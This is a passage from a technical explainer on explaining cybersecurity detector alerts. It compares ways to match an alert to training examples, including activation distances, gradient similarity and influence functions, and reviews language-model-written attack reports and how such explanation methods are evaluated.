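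| Word starts cmd.exe | Excel starts PowerShell | Command and scripting interpreter |
| The shell downloads update.exe | PowerShell downloads tool.exe | Ingress tool transfer |

The shared pattern is the list of techniques in the last column. An analyst can read it in seconds, and anyone who applies the same rules will get the same list. Whether two attacks share a pattern depends on how broad the technique names are. With names as broad as "execution", almost any two attacks will share one, but with names as narrow as "uses PowerShell", the two traces in the ANUBIS example will share nothing.

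This would bring back the handwritten rules that Anjum and colleagues wanted to avoid, but a missing rule would do less harm than in HOLMES, because the network would still raise the alert and the analyst would see one unnamed event.

Another method is to align the two traces, much as *POIROT* aligns a written report with a provenance graph. The software pairs events that play the same role, keeps them in order and leaves a gap where an event in one trace has no counterpart in the other. In the ANUBIS example, it would pair cmd.exe with PowerShell and Firefox with Internet Explorer, provided someone had specified which programs are alike. The gaps can be as useful as the pairs. If the attacker in the matched example later deleted the system's logs and the flagged trace has no such event, the analyst might want to save the logs immediately.

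The software could also test the pattern by aligning the flagged trace with a hundred training attacks chosen at random. If forty of them fit as well as the matched example, the pattern can't be the reason the matched example was chosen over them.

Neither method involves the network, so both could produce a pattern that is correct and had no effect on the match. To find out what did have an effect, the software can change one part of the flagged trace at a time and recompute the distance to the matched example. Here are some invented results for a match with an original distance of 0.15:

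| What the software replaces with typical values | New distance |
|---|---|
| Names of the parent processes | 0.17 |
| Types of event | 0.22 |
| Timing | 0.61 |

In this case, the match depends mostly on timing. The software could do the same with the matched example and then highlight the parts of both traces that matter most. An analyst who saw two highlighted columns of time gaps would know not to give too much weight to the browser that appears in both traces.

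Replacing some values in a trace can produce one that no real computer would generate, and the network's response to it may mean little. In ANUBIS, the software would also have to keep the random weights fixed, or the distance would change even if the trace didn't. Still, replacing values is the only one of these methods that examines how the network responds to the traces. It could be combined with technique names, so that the analyst sees both what the attacks have in common and which parts of the trace affected the match.

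### Attack stories written by language models

Since 2025, several research groups have used large language models to write the attack story. In these systems, a detector picks out suspicious activity and the language model interprets it, without looking for a matched attack.

OCR-APT's detector is a neural network that learns what normal activity looks like and flags groups of connected events that depart from it. Software turns each group into sentences in chronological order. A language model then lists the indicators of compromise, which are the files, programs and network addresses that point to the attack. The software removes any that don't appear in the records, and the language model writes a report from the rest. It merges the reports on the separate groups into one, then searches the provenance graph for more about the most important indicators. When Aly and colleagues instead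 asked for the whole report in a single prompt, the model left out more of the attack and invented programs, including one called "malicious.exe".

The check against the records confirms that a program exists, but not that it did anything wrong. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) found that reports published by the OCR-APT team described routine monitoring commands as reconnaissance by an attacker. One report described a standard backup task as an attempt to gain higher privileges and stay on the machine. The language model had general information about attacks but no record of what was normal on this computer.

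ANCHOR, Zheng and colleagues' system, supplies that record. When the detector flags activity, ANCHOR retrieves descriptions of how the same programs normally behave and gives them to the model along with a list of high-risk behaviours. It also keeps the model's high-confidence findings, so that the model can connect an event with one from the day before. In one test, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 indicators. Without the descriptions of normal behaviour and the earlier findings, it recovered 7.

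*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four language-model agents. One checks alerts against normal behaviour, and another follows the events around each confirmed indicator. A third looks for gaps in the story. For example, if the attacker has moved to another machine but there is no sign of stolen passwords, this agent prompts the others to look for the theft. The fourth writes the report.

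All three groups tested their systems on recordings of staged attacks from DARPA programmes. These are the combined results:

| System and language model | Test data | Indicators recovered | Indicators placed in the right stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-APT, GPT-4o-mini | Six computers | 42 of 57 | Not reported |
| OCR-APT, GPT-4o-mini, as scored by the ANCHOR team | Two computers | 16 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
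| ANCHOR, GPT-4o-mini | The same two computers | 20 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| ProvAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Five attacks | 33 of 49 | Not reported |
| ProvAgent, GPT-5.2 | Five attacks | 40 of 49 | Not reported |

The stages are steps of an intrusion, such as initial compromise, reconnaissance and data theft. The OCR-APT and ProvAgent papers list the stages that each report covered, but not whether the report put each indicator in the right stage. ANCHOR's stories are the most complete on the two computers where the systems can be compared directly, but they put fewer than half of the indicators in the right stage. Across all six datasets that Zheng and colleagues used, ANCHOR recovered 54 of 84 indicators and placed 31 correctly. An analyst could use such a story to find the files and addresses involved, but shouldn't rely on it to explain what the attacker was doing with them.

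The rows for different test data aren't comparable, because each team decided what to count. Aly and colleagues report that OCR-APT found 11 of 16 indicators on one of the computers. When Zheng and colleagues ran it with a different language model, it found 7. Yan and colleagues merged duplicate indicators and looked at a single attack on that computer. They report that OCR-APT found one or two of seven indicators, depending on the model.

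These figures also don't measure how much of a story is false. A report that blamed every program on the computer would recover every indicator. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it counts false alarms. It tested nine language models on writing attack narratives and listing indicators. On recordings of one type of computer from a 2018 exercise, the models' precision averaged 0.84. On noisier recordings from a 2019 exercise, it averaged 0.24, so about three in four detections were wrong. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers had centred each log on a known attack. All nine models are older than the best available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. These scores are for detections, and the study's main results don't score the narratives separately.

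### Whether these stories explain the detector

A language model can write an accurate story without any information about why the detector raised the alert. In OCR-APT, the clearest example, Aly and colleagues withhold file paths and network addresses from the detector so that it learns how attacks behave instead of memorising particular names. The language model does receive these details. If its report lists a program as suspicious because it ran from a temporary folder, that may be a good reason to investigate, but it can't be why the detector raised the alert.

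The story can include things the detector missed. On one computer in the OpTC data, the attackers had hidden a malicious program in an update for the text editor Notepad++. OCR-APT's detector didn't flag the program, but the language model found it while searching around the other indicators. This made the report more useful to an analyst, but it didn't make the report a better explanation of the detector.

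ANCHOR prompts the language model to give reasons and name the descriptions of normal behaviour and the risky behaviours it relied on. The instructions Zheng and colleagues published don't list the detector's scores among the model's inputs, but they do describe the activity as "suspicious" before telling the model to decide whether it is. The model therefore gives its own reasons for or against an attack, and the detector may have responded to different evidence.

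ProvAgent comes closest to explaining its detector, although the explanation doesn't come from the language models. Yan and colleagues train a neural network so that programs with the same name have similar activations. For each name, they compute the average activation in normal use and the maximum allowed distance from it. The detector raises an alert if a program exceeds that distance or is closer to another program's average than to its own. The analyst can then learn, for example, that a process called nginx, which should be a web server, is behaving like find, a file-search tool.

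This is similar to a matched example, but the comparison is with normal programs instead of past attacks. The detector also uses this comparison to reach its decision, whereas ANUBIS looks for a match only after the network has classified the trace. The explanation still doesn't identify which actions made `nginx` resemble `find`. If `nginx` exceeds its limit but is still closest to its own average, the analyst learns only that it is behaving unusually.

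Even so, the name of the other program can help an analyst dismiss a false alarm. Yan and colleagues found that most of their detector's false alarms came from programs that make similar requests to the operating system. For example, the detector could confuse mv, which moves files, with sleep, which only waits. If an analyst sees that mv triggered an alert by behaving like sleep, they have little reason to suspect an attack.

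## What other ways are there to choose the training example?

ANUBIS returns the training attack with the smallest average distance from the alert. Another formula could return a different attack from the same network and data, because the formulas don't all measure the same thing. Some find examples that the network represents in nearly the same way as the alert. Others estimate which examples affected the prediction by changing the network during training. An analyst, though, may only want an example that a person would call similar.

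The network may represent the alert in which Word starts cmd.exe almost exactly like an attack in which Excel starts PowerShell. The training example that raised the alert's score most might instead be a maintenance script mislabelled as an attack. An analyst looking for a similar case by hand would probably choose an earlier phishing attack through Word.

### Distance between inputs

The simplest measure leaves the network out. For a flagged trace T and a training trace S, it is the straight-line distance between the two lists of input numbers:

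```
d(T, S) = ‖ T − S ‖
```

Traces are similar by this measure if their features have similar values. Comparing them takes little computation because the software never has to run the network. But the measure would return the same example whatever the network had learned. It may not suit a person either, since much of the input to ANUBIS describes timing and event counts. The result also depends on the units. If one feature is the time since the parent event in seconds, a difference of five minutes could outweigh every other difference between two traces.

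Developers can reduce these problems by giving each feature a weight taken from the network. The Korean group that paired networks with stored cases in 1999 tried a weight called sensitivity, which is the average change in the network's prediction when a feature is set to zero in each training example. These weights are the same for every input. Other methods compute new weights for each input, so timing could matter a lot for an attack run by a script and hardly at all for one typed by hand. Keane and Kenny report that weights specific to each input did much better in the group's later tests.

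### Distance between activations

Software can also compare activations, as Caruana's did for pneumonia patients. A common choice is the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its prediction directly:

```
d(T, S) = ‖ Lk(T) − Lk(S) ‖
```

Two traces are similar by this measure if the network computes its predictions for them from nearly the same numbers. Differences that earlier layers have filtered out don't count.

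Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, also tested a measure that covers all the hidden layers. It joins their activations into one long vector and computes a single distance, which is equivalent to this:

```
d(T, S) = √( ‖L1(T) − L1(S)‖² + ... + ‖Lk(T) − Lk(S)‖² )
```

This differs slightly from the average that ANUBIS uses, because squaring gives one large difference more weight than several small ones. Suppose one training attack is 0.3 from the alert at each of two layers, and another is 0.5 away at one layer and identical at the other. The average distances are 0.3 and 0.25, so ANUBIS would return the second attack. The joined distances are 0.42 and 0.5, so a method that used them would return the first.

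Using one layer can change the result too. In the toy case used earlier to illustrate the ANUBIS formula, these were the activations:

| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged trace | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Attack A | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attack B | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 |

Averaging over the layers returns A, and the last layer alone returns B. If the last layer's single number is the predicted probability of an attack, all training attacks with a score of 0.8 would match equally well. Exact ties are unlikely in a real hidden layer, which outputs many numbers, but matches in layers closer to the output still depend more on the prediction and less on how the attack unfolded.

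All these measures take little computation once the software has stored the activations of the training examples. If a layer outputs 128 numbers, the activations for the roughly 18,000 training attacks from the first day of the ANUBIS data would take up about 9 megabytes, and an ordinary computer could search them in a fraction of a second.

### Direction and length

Distance is only one way to compare two vectors. Two others are the dot product and cosine similarity:

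```
dot product:        a · b     = a1 × b1 + a2 × b2 + ...
cosine similarity:  cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ )
```

The dot product grows with the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity divides the length out and depends only on their directions. Suppose the flagged trace has the activation (1, 0):

| Activation of the training attack | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
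| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, 10) | 5 | 0.45 | 10.8 |

The dot product ranks (5, 10) first, although the other attack has the same activation as the flagged trace. Cosine similarity and distance both choose that other attack. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with very long vectors could come first for many different inputs, regardless of class. If this happened in a security tool, the analyst would see the same few attacks beside many unrelated alerts.

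Because cosine similarity ignores length, it can treat a borderline trace and a fairly clear attack as a perfect match. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but if the output layer gives the first number a weight of 0.2, they could lead to attack probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.88.

### Weighting activations by their contribution

A large activation has no effect on the prediction if the network then multiplies it by zero. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore compare contributions instead of activations:

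```
contribution of number i = activation i × weight from i to the predicted class
```

The software computes these products for the flagged trace and each training example, then measures the distance between the flagged trace's products and each example's. Two traces are close if the same parts of the activation support the prediction to a similar degree.

Suppose the toy network computes its final probability with a weight of 2.7 on the first layer's first number and 0 on its second. With a constant of −1.04 added, these weights produce the probabilities in the toy case. The contributions are (2.43, 0) for the flagged trace, (1.89, 0) for A and (2.43, 0) for B. The flagged trace is therefore 0.54 from A and 0 from B, so the software returns B. The difference of 0.4 that counted against B in the ANUBIS average is no longer counted, because it didn't affect the prediction.

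That helps an engineer who wants to know what the prediction depended on, but it may not help an analyst. If the second number reflected whether the attacker had moved to another machine, the analyst would care about the difference even though it didn't affect the network's prediction.

The product works only if the chosen layer feeds directly into the output. When there are layers in between, Kenny and Keane use DeepLIFT, which passes the contributions back through the network from the output. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) explain that cases chosen by contributions tend to belong to the class the network predicted and to share the features that mattered for the prediction. On image data, the nearest case by contributions belonged to the predicted class 99.6% of the time, compared with 85% for plain activations.

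Computing contributions takes longer than recording activations. On a laptop, Kenny and Keane needed about 40 seconds to compute contributions for 67,557 board-game positions with 126 features each, and nearly two hours for 60,000 images with 1,000 features each. This step only has to be done once. After that, weighting each new input took less than 30 seconds, and finding its nearest cases took less than 0.05 seconds.

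A twin system pairs a neural network with a separate case-based program that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the program explains them. Keane and Kenny found 21 distinct twin systems when they searched the literature in early 2019. ANUBIS divides the work similarly, but its search covers only the attack half of the data.

Searching the other half would instead find the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training example from another class. When Kenny and Keane's network correctly classified a handwritten 4, the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9, which drew attention to the gap at the top of the 4. For the Word alert, it could be an accounting program's document that opens a command prompt every Friday. An analyst who saw this document beside the matched attack could check which one the alert resembled more.

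### Estimating what a training example changed

A training example can closely resemble the alert but have had little effect on the network. If Anjum and colleagues had left out one copy of a repeated attack trace, the network would have learned nearly the same thing from the other copies. The same could be true of leaving out one of several similar traces from the same intrusion.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the network and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 18,000 training attacks, at an hour per retraining, would take two years. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the work. Developers can retrain on a limited number of subsets of the data or use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining.

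Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a gradient-based estimate from statistics to neural networks. It starts from the loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits its label. The gradient of the loss, written ∇loss, lists how fast the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. For a training set of n examples, the estimate is:

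```
change in loss on T if S is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇loss(T)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇loss(S)
```

H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If moving the weights in some direction would barely change the loss on the other training examples, removing S can move the weights a long way in that direction. The true label of an alert is usually unknown, so the software uses the predicted one.

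A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it predicts how long a backup takes, always gives the same answer, and has a loss of half the squared error. After training on 100 backups, it predicts their average, 30 minutes. One of them took 129 minutes. H is 1, and the gradient for the long backup is 30 − 129 = −99. For a new backup that takes 20 minutes, the gradient is 30 − 20 = 10. The formula gives:

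```
(1/100) × 10 × 1 × (−99) = −9.9
```

If we actually remove the long backup, the average falls to 29 minutes and the loss on the new backup falls from 50 to 40.5. The estimate is close to this change of −9.5, and it shows that the long backup made this prediction worse. If the new backup had taken 40 minutes, the same training example would have made the prediction better.

A training example can therefore strongly influence a prediction without being at all similar to the input. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on images of dogs and fish, using features from a large neural network. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise one fish were dogs whose features were nothing like the fish's. They presumably helped to place the boundary between the classes. A harmless trace could likewise help a detector recognise an attack, by helping it learn which uses of a command shell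 are normal. ANUBIS would never return such a trace, and seeing one without an explanation would probably confuse an analyst.

An engineer who maintains a detector would have more use for this method. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the data. Three of these four had returned, and the model made mistakes on many other children. The cause was not clear from the model's weights. But for one child the model had got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. An engineer might use the same method to trace a false alarm to a few badly labelled scripts.

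The gradient also tends to be large for examples that the model fits poorly, so unusual and mislabelled examples can dominate the results, which is the same problem with vector length as before. Hanawa and colleagues show that an influence function can be written as a dot product of adjusted gradients. It can therefore return the same few extreme examples for many inputs. This helps with finding bad labels but is less useful for explaining an alert.

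Influence functions also take a lot of computation. Computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a network with p weights and n training examples. With 100,000 weights, H has ten billion entries, and p³ is a million billion. Koh and Liang avoid building H by estimating its effect on one gradient from randomly sampled training examples, which brings the total closer to n × p operations per input. Explaining one alert can still take about as much work as a pass through the whole training set. Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of their tests on a network with 2.2 million weights because the calculation took too long.

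The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has only one minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested it on a network that broke these assumptions. The estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes Koh and Liang measured after removing examples and continuing the training. That network had only 2,616 weights, so the result may not hold for large networks.

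### Similarity of gradients

A cheaper measure compares the gradients directly and leaves out H:

```
similarity(T, S) = cos( ∇loss(T), ∇loss(S) )
```

Two traces are similar if training on either one would push the network's weights in the same direction. The dot product of the gradients estimates how much a small training step on S would reduce the loss on T, and the cosine removes the effect of the gradients' lengths. Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen measures and recommend the cosine.

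For a network's final layer, the cosine splits into two parts:

```
cos( ∇loss(T), ∇loss(S) ) = cos( error(T), error(S) ) × cos( Lk(T), Lk(S) )
```

Here Lk is the last hidden layer, and the error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose a detector gives a training attack a 0.7 probability of being an attack. The error is then −0.3 for "attack" and +0.3 for "harmless". The cosine between this error and that of any other attack is 1 because the signs match, while for a harmless trace the signs are reversed and the cosine is −1. The measure therefore gives higher scores to examples with the same label as the prediction.

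With only two classes, the error has no further effect. ANUBIS already excludes harmless traces, so at the final layer this measure would rank the attacks in the same order as the cosine similarity of their activations. The order could change only if the measure used gradients from earlier layers.

Here is how the measures compare on the toy case. The contributions and gradients are for the two weights that connect the first layer to the output:

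| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance over both layers | 0.15 | 0.20 | A |
| Distance with both layers joined | 0.22 | 0.40 | A |
| Distance at the last layer | 0.10 | 0 | B |
| Distance between contributions | 0.54 | 0 | B |
| Dot product, first layer | 0.64 | 0.86 | B |
| Cosine similarity, first layer | 1.00 | 0.92 | A |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.038 | 0.034 | A |
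| Cosine similarity of gradients | 1.00 | 0.92 | A |

Low values mean a close match for the distances, and high values mean a close match for the other measures. The dot product of activations selects B because B's vector is longer. The dot product of gradients selects A partly because the network is less certain about A, which makes A's gradient longer. Influence functions are not in the table because they would need the whole training set.

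Gradients take far more storage than activations, because each gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. For a network with 100,000 weights, the gradients of 18,000 training attacks would fill about 7 gigabytes, while the same attacks' activations from a 128-unit layer would fill about 9 megabytes.

### Recent work on data attribution

Researchers now use the term "training data attribution" for methods that trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Training is partly random, so two networks trained on the same data can end up different, and most methods estimate what would happen on average across training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom that analyzes one particular network. If developers fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and every step of training is smooth, the method can compute the influence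 function exactly by differentiating through all of training.

This removes the error from approximating H, but the prediction about removal is still inexact because an influence function extrapolates in a straight line from a very small change to a complete removal. In the backup example, H was exact and the estimate was still off by 0.4. *MathaMAGICal* also finds that whether the results are valid depends on how developers trained the network, so they may have to plan for attribution before they build the detector.

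TRAK, a 2023 method, saves time by compressing the gradients. *Traceprop* (2026) reports that TRAK took 691 seconds on a graphics processor for a small image classifier, using five saved versions of the network. TRAK scored 0.029, where 1 means that the estimates perfectly rank the effects of retraining on different parts of the data. Its estimates were close to useless in that setup, though other settings might give better ones.

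Another approach is to accept the randomness and treat each attribution score as a range of possible values. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work that does this, and itself scores training examples by the information that a model would lose without them. Using ranges would suit ANUBIS, whose weights vary from draw to draw. The software could repeat its search with a hundred draws and report, for example, that attack A came first in 60 of them and attack B in 35, so an analyst would know that the choice was fairly close.

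The more elaborate methods may not find better examples. Some benchmarks test whether a method can find training examples already known to support an answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, an ordinary keyword-search formula, beats gradient-based methods on some of these benchmarks and loses to them on others. In one comparison on text classification, simple similarity measures did as well as influence functions. Keyword search doesn't use the network at all, so its success suggests that these benchmarks partly measure whether a method finds examples that a person would recognise as relevant. A security team that only wants a useful past case could reasonably try keyword search first.

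### Letting the retrieved cases decide

In all these methods, the network makes the prediction and the software then looks for a matching example. The software could instead find the examples first and use their labels to make the prediction. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a neural network as usual, record the output of its last hidden layer for each training example, and replace its final classifier with a simpler one. With nearest neighbours, this classifier finds the k training examples closest to the new input and predicts their most common label. The researchers also tried a decision tree, which predicts the most common label among the training examples in the same branch, and clustering, which groups the training data into two or three clusters and predicts the label of the nearest cluster.

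They tested these classifiers on three language models and two tasks, detecting toxic text and judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are the changes from the original networks, in percentage points:

| Replacement classifier | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.8 to +1.0 | −5.6 to +1.4 |
| Decision tree | −0.9 to +0.3 | −11.9 to +0.2 |
| Clusters | −2.8 to −0.1 | −4.6 to 0 |

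The effect on accuracy is small, but the largest losses in recall would worry a security team. With one language model, using nearest neighbours reduced recall on toxic text from 73.9% to 68.3%. Toxic text made up about a quarter of that dataset, and attacks are much rarer. If the five nearest neighbours vote with equal weight, the detector flags a new trace only when at least three of them are attacks. It will therefore miss a technique that appears only twice in the training data unless another attack is also among the five.

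A nearest-neighbour detector would also need to do more searching than ANUBIS, because it would have to run a search for every trace it receives and include the harmless examples. There are about four million of these for each day of the ANUBIS data, and their activations, at 128 numbers each, would fill about 2 gigabytes. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an earlier system, searches at every layer, so it needs even more storage.

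In return, the explanation is faithful to the new classifier. If only the five neighbours voted and the analyst sees all five, the analyst knows exactly which cases produced the prediction. Su and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the original network, which may give a different answer for the same input. The explanation also becomes less faithful if the software shows only some of the neighbours that voted. After a vote of three to two, an analyst who saw only the nearest attack would not know that two harmless traces were almost as close.

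Su and colleagues also counted how many training examples they had to remove before the vote changed. With nearest neighbours, the median was 211 for toxic text and about 78 for the sentence task. So even when the answer comes from a vote among training examples, removing the closest one would rarely change it. They kept the network's activations fixed, although the removed examples had helped to train it. Retraining the network without those examples could change which training examples are closest to the alert.

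## Does the matched example reflect what the network has learned?

ANUBIS picks its matched example by comparing activations, so the choice depends on the network. But an untrained network produces activations too, and two traces with nearly identical inputs will have similar activations whatever the weights are. The match is evidence of what the network has learned only if training changed which attack was closest. Anjum and colleagues don't test whether it did, but they conclude from the single match they display that ANUBIS "learned about higher level patterns".

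### Replacing the network with a random one

Hanawa and colleagues put each of their fourteen similarity measures through three tests, which they regard as minimum requirements. They trained neural networks and simpler logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers, on six public datasets: two of images, two of short texts and two of tables. They trained each model ten times and each time looked for matches for 500 test inputs.

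Their randomisation test checks whether a measure depends on training at all. For each test input, the software ranks all the training examples by similarity, first with the trained network and then with a network of the same design whose weights are random. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the two rankings. If d is the number of places an example moves between them and there are n examples, the formula is:

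```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / ( n × (n² − 1) )
```

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose the trained network ranks five attacks in the order A, B, C, D, E and the random network ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four attacks moved by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If a measure regularly scores this high, training has had little effect on its rankings, and they can't explain much about the trained network.

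These are the average correlations for the neural networks:

| Data and network | Distance at last hidden layer | Distance over all hidden layers | Cosine similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.79 | −0.07 |
| Photographs, larger network | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Photographs, smaller network | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Questions, LSTM | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| News, LSTM | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
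| Vehicle measurements | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Image regions, as measurements | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

Hanawa and colleagues judge that the distance over all layers fails their test because its correlation was above 0.7 on two datasets. They name these as the digits and the vehicles in the main text, but in their detailed results the high values are for the digits and the image regions. They judge that the distance at the last layer passes, although its correlation was 0.62 on the image regions, so the cutoff between passing and failing is not very clear.

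The early layers probably explain the difference. A layer with random weights still applies the same function to every input, so inputs that are close together usually produce activations that are close together. Later layers can distort these distances more. A measure that includes the early layers therefore partly reflects the similarity between the inputs themselves, which does not depend on training.

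Of the measures tested, the distance over all layers is the closest to the one in ANUBIS, so its failure casts doubt on ANUBIS's matches. The result may not carry over, because ANUBIS averages the layers' distances instead of joining their activations, uses a Bayesian network, and probably leaves out its LSTM layers. The two tested networks most like the one in ANUBIS are the LSTMs, and their correlations were only 0.25 and 0.17. Matches in ANUBIS may depend heavily on training, but nobody has shown that they do.

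Anjum and colleagues could run the test on ANUBIS itself. They would have to randomise the LSTM layers as well as the Bayesian ones, since otherwise the Bayesian layers would still receive inputs shaped by training. They should also count how often the closest attack changes, because the analyst sees only that one. In the example with five attacks, the match changes from A to B even though the correlation is 0.8.

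A bad result would need careful interpretation, because *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that feature attribution methods can fail this kind of test for reasons other than ignoring the network's weights. It also cites findings that the result depends on the task. In ANUBIS, for instance, a flagged trace may have a near-duplicate among the training attacks. Almost any network, trained or not, would return that duplicate, which may well be the best match available.

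Even rankings from an untrained network can be informative. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network and 500 training examples. For each of 100 test inputs, the researchers removed the training examples that a method ranked as most influential, retrained the network and checked whether its prediction became wrong. Removing examples based on rankings from a randomly initialised network still worked better than removing them at random.

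Passing a randomisation test wouldn't be enough either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these tests necessary but not sufficient, again for feature attribution. For example, software could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator that picks a training attack. The match would change whenever the weights did, but it wouldn't explain the alert.

### Whether the match comes from the predicted class

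The other two tests examine plausibility. The class test checks whether the closest training example belongs to the class the network predicted. Hanawa and colleagues argue that if software shows a similar dog to explain why an image is a cat, users may stop trusting the model even when it is right.

The subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues merged each dataset's original classes at random into two large ones, so that cats and lorries might both belong to class A, and trained the network to tell only A from B. They then checked whether the closest example to a cat was another cat. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

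| Measure | Randomisation test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Failed | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance at last hidden layer | Passed | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Distance over all hidden layers | Failed | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.75 |

One of their examples comes from an LSTM trained to sort news headlines. The network correctly filed a headline about a California poll that favoured John Kerry under world news. The closest training headline by distance, whether measured at the last layer or over all layers, was about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas and was labelled science and technology. The cosine similarity of gradients returned a headline about a poll that had George Bush two points ahead of Kerry, but so did the cosine similarity of the inputs, which doesn't use the network.

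The gradient measure's near-perfect class score comes partly from its formula, which favours examples with the predicted label. ANUBIS searches only the training attacks, and only after it has predicted an attack, so the match always has the predicted class. It would score 100% on this test with any formula, or if it picked an attack at random.

The label on a matched example therefore adds no evidence that the alert is real. ANUBIS raised 394 false alarms over the three test days, and any that qualified for a match would have been matched to an attack. If ANUBIS flagged the accounting document that opens a command prompt every Friday, the analyst would see only the closest attack, even if that attack were at a distance of 0.40 and last Friday's harmless run were at 0.10.

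### What a search of the harmless traces would show

If ANUBIS searched both kinds of trace, it could show the analyst that this alert is four times closer to a harmless trace than to an attack. The same search could show an engineer that the network has put the boundary between attacks and harmless activity in the wrong place. If a real attack turned out to be very close to a training trace labelled harmless, that trace might be a mislabelled attack.

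The search wouldn't expose every false alarm. Training pushes the activations of attacks and harmless traces apart, so if the network mistakes a harmless trace for an attack, the nearest training examples may be mostly attacks too. This is especially likely in the last layer. In Hanawa and colleagues' larger image network, the closest example at the last layer belonged to the predicted class almost every time, compared with 93% of the time when distance was measured over all layers. ANUBIS averages over several layers, so it has a better chance of finding a harmless neighbour than a search at the last layer alone.

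A harmless trace could also be the closest match to a real attack by chance, because the first day's training data contain about 4 million harmless traces and only 18,000 attacks. The developers would need to compare the distances to the nearest harmless trace and the nearest attack for a set of known attacks and known false alarms, and work out how much closer the harmless trace has to be before it casts doubt on an alert.

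The amount of computation looks manageable. If each activation has 128 numbers, comparing one alert with 4 million stored activations takes about 500 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. ANUBIS would need to run the search only for its alerts, but it would have to keep the network's random weights fixed to reuse the stored activations.

### Whether the match is the same kind of attack

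The subclass test is more useful for ANUBIS, because "attack" covers many different activities. Anjum and colleagues list three kinds of attack in their data. All three involve running code remotely, but one adds shellcode injection, another movement between machines, and the third password theft. All three occur on the first day, so the researchers could label that day's alerts by kind and count how many have a matched example of the same kind. If the three kinds were equally common, a random choice would be right a third of the time.

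On this test, the distance over all layers did better than the distance over the last layer alone, scoring 0.69 against 0.63. The published averages somewhat favor the gradient measure because they include the logistic regression models, on which the hidden-layer measures can't run. Across the seven neural networks alone, the gradient measure averages about 0.72, and the cosine similarity of all the hidden layers about 0.74. Hanawa and colleagues' results therefore give little reason to switch ANUBIS to gradients for matching an alert to the right kind of case.

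The scores are less impressive when compared with chance. The news data have four topics, which Hanawa and colleagues merged into two classes. If each class had two topics, a random headline from the right class would have the right topic half the time. The distance over all layers scored 0.58 and the gradient measure 0.65. When the researchers required all ten of the closest headlines to have the right topic, the scores were 0.01 and 0.04.

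Even a high score wouldn't show that the match reflects what the network has learned, because the distance between inputs scored 0.64 without using a network. A network trained only to separate attacks from harmless activity may have learned nothing about kinds of attack. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this problem by plotting their networks' activations, and found fairly clear groups for the digits and the questions but vague ones for the photographs and the news. If a network treats password theft and shellcode injection alike, a match between them is faithful even if it looks odd to an analyst.

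### Planting a shortcut for the match to reveal

Hanawa and colleagues published these results in 2021, and evaluation has remained a weak point since. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) write in *quanda* that researchers have put limited effort into evaluating methods that trace predictions to training data, and they offer a software toolkit for evaluating them.

A more direct test is to teach the network a specific association and see whether the matches reveal it. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) does this with images. It adds the same artificial mark to some of the training images of one class, so that the network can learn to associate the mark with that class. It then puts the mark on test images from other classes and keeps those that the network assigns to the marked class. A method that reflects what the network learned should match these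 misclassified images to marked training images.

The researchers also repeated the class and subclass tests, and tested how well each method finds training images with wrong labels. These are some of their results on handwritten digits:

| Method | Class | Subclass | Wrong labels | Planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
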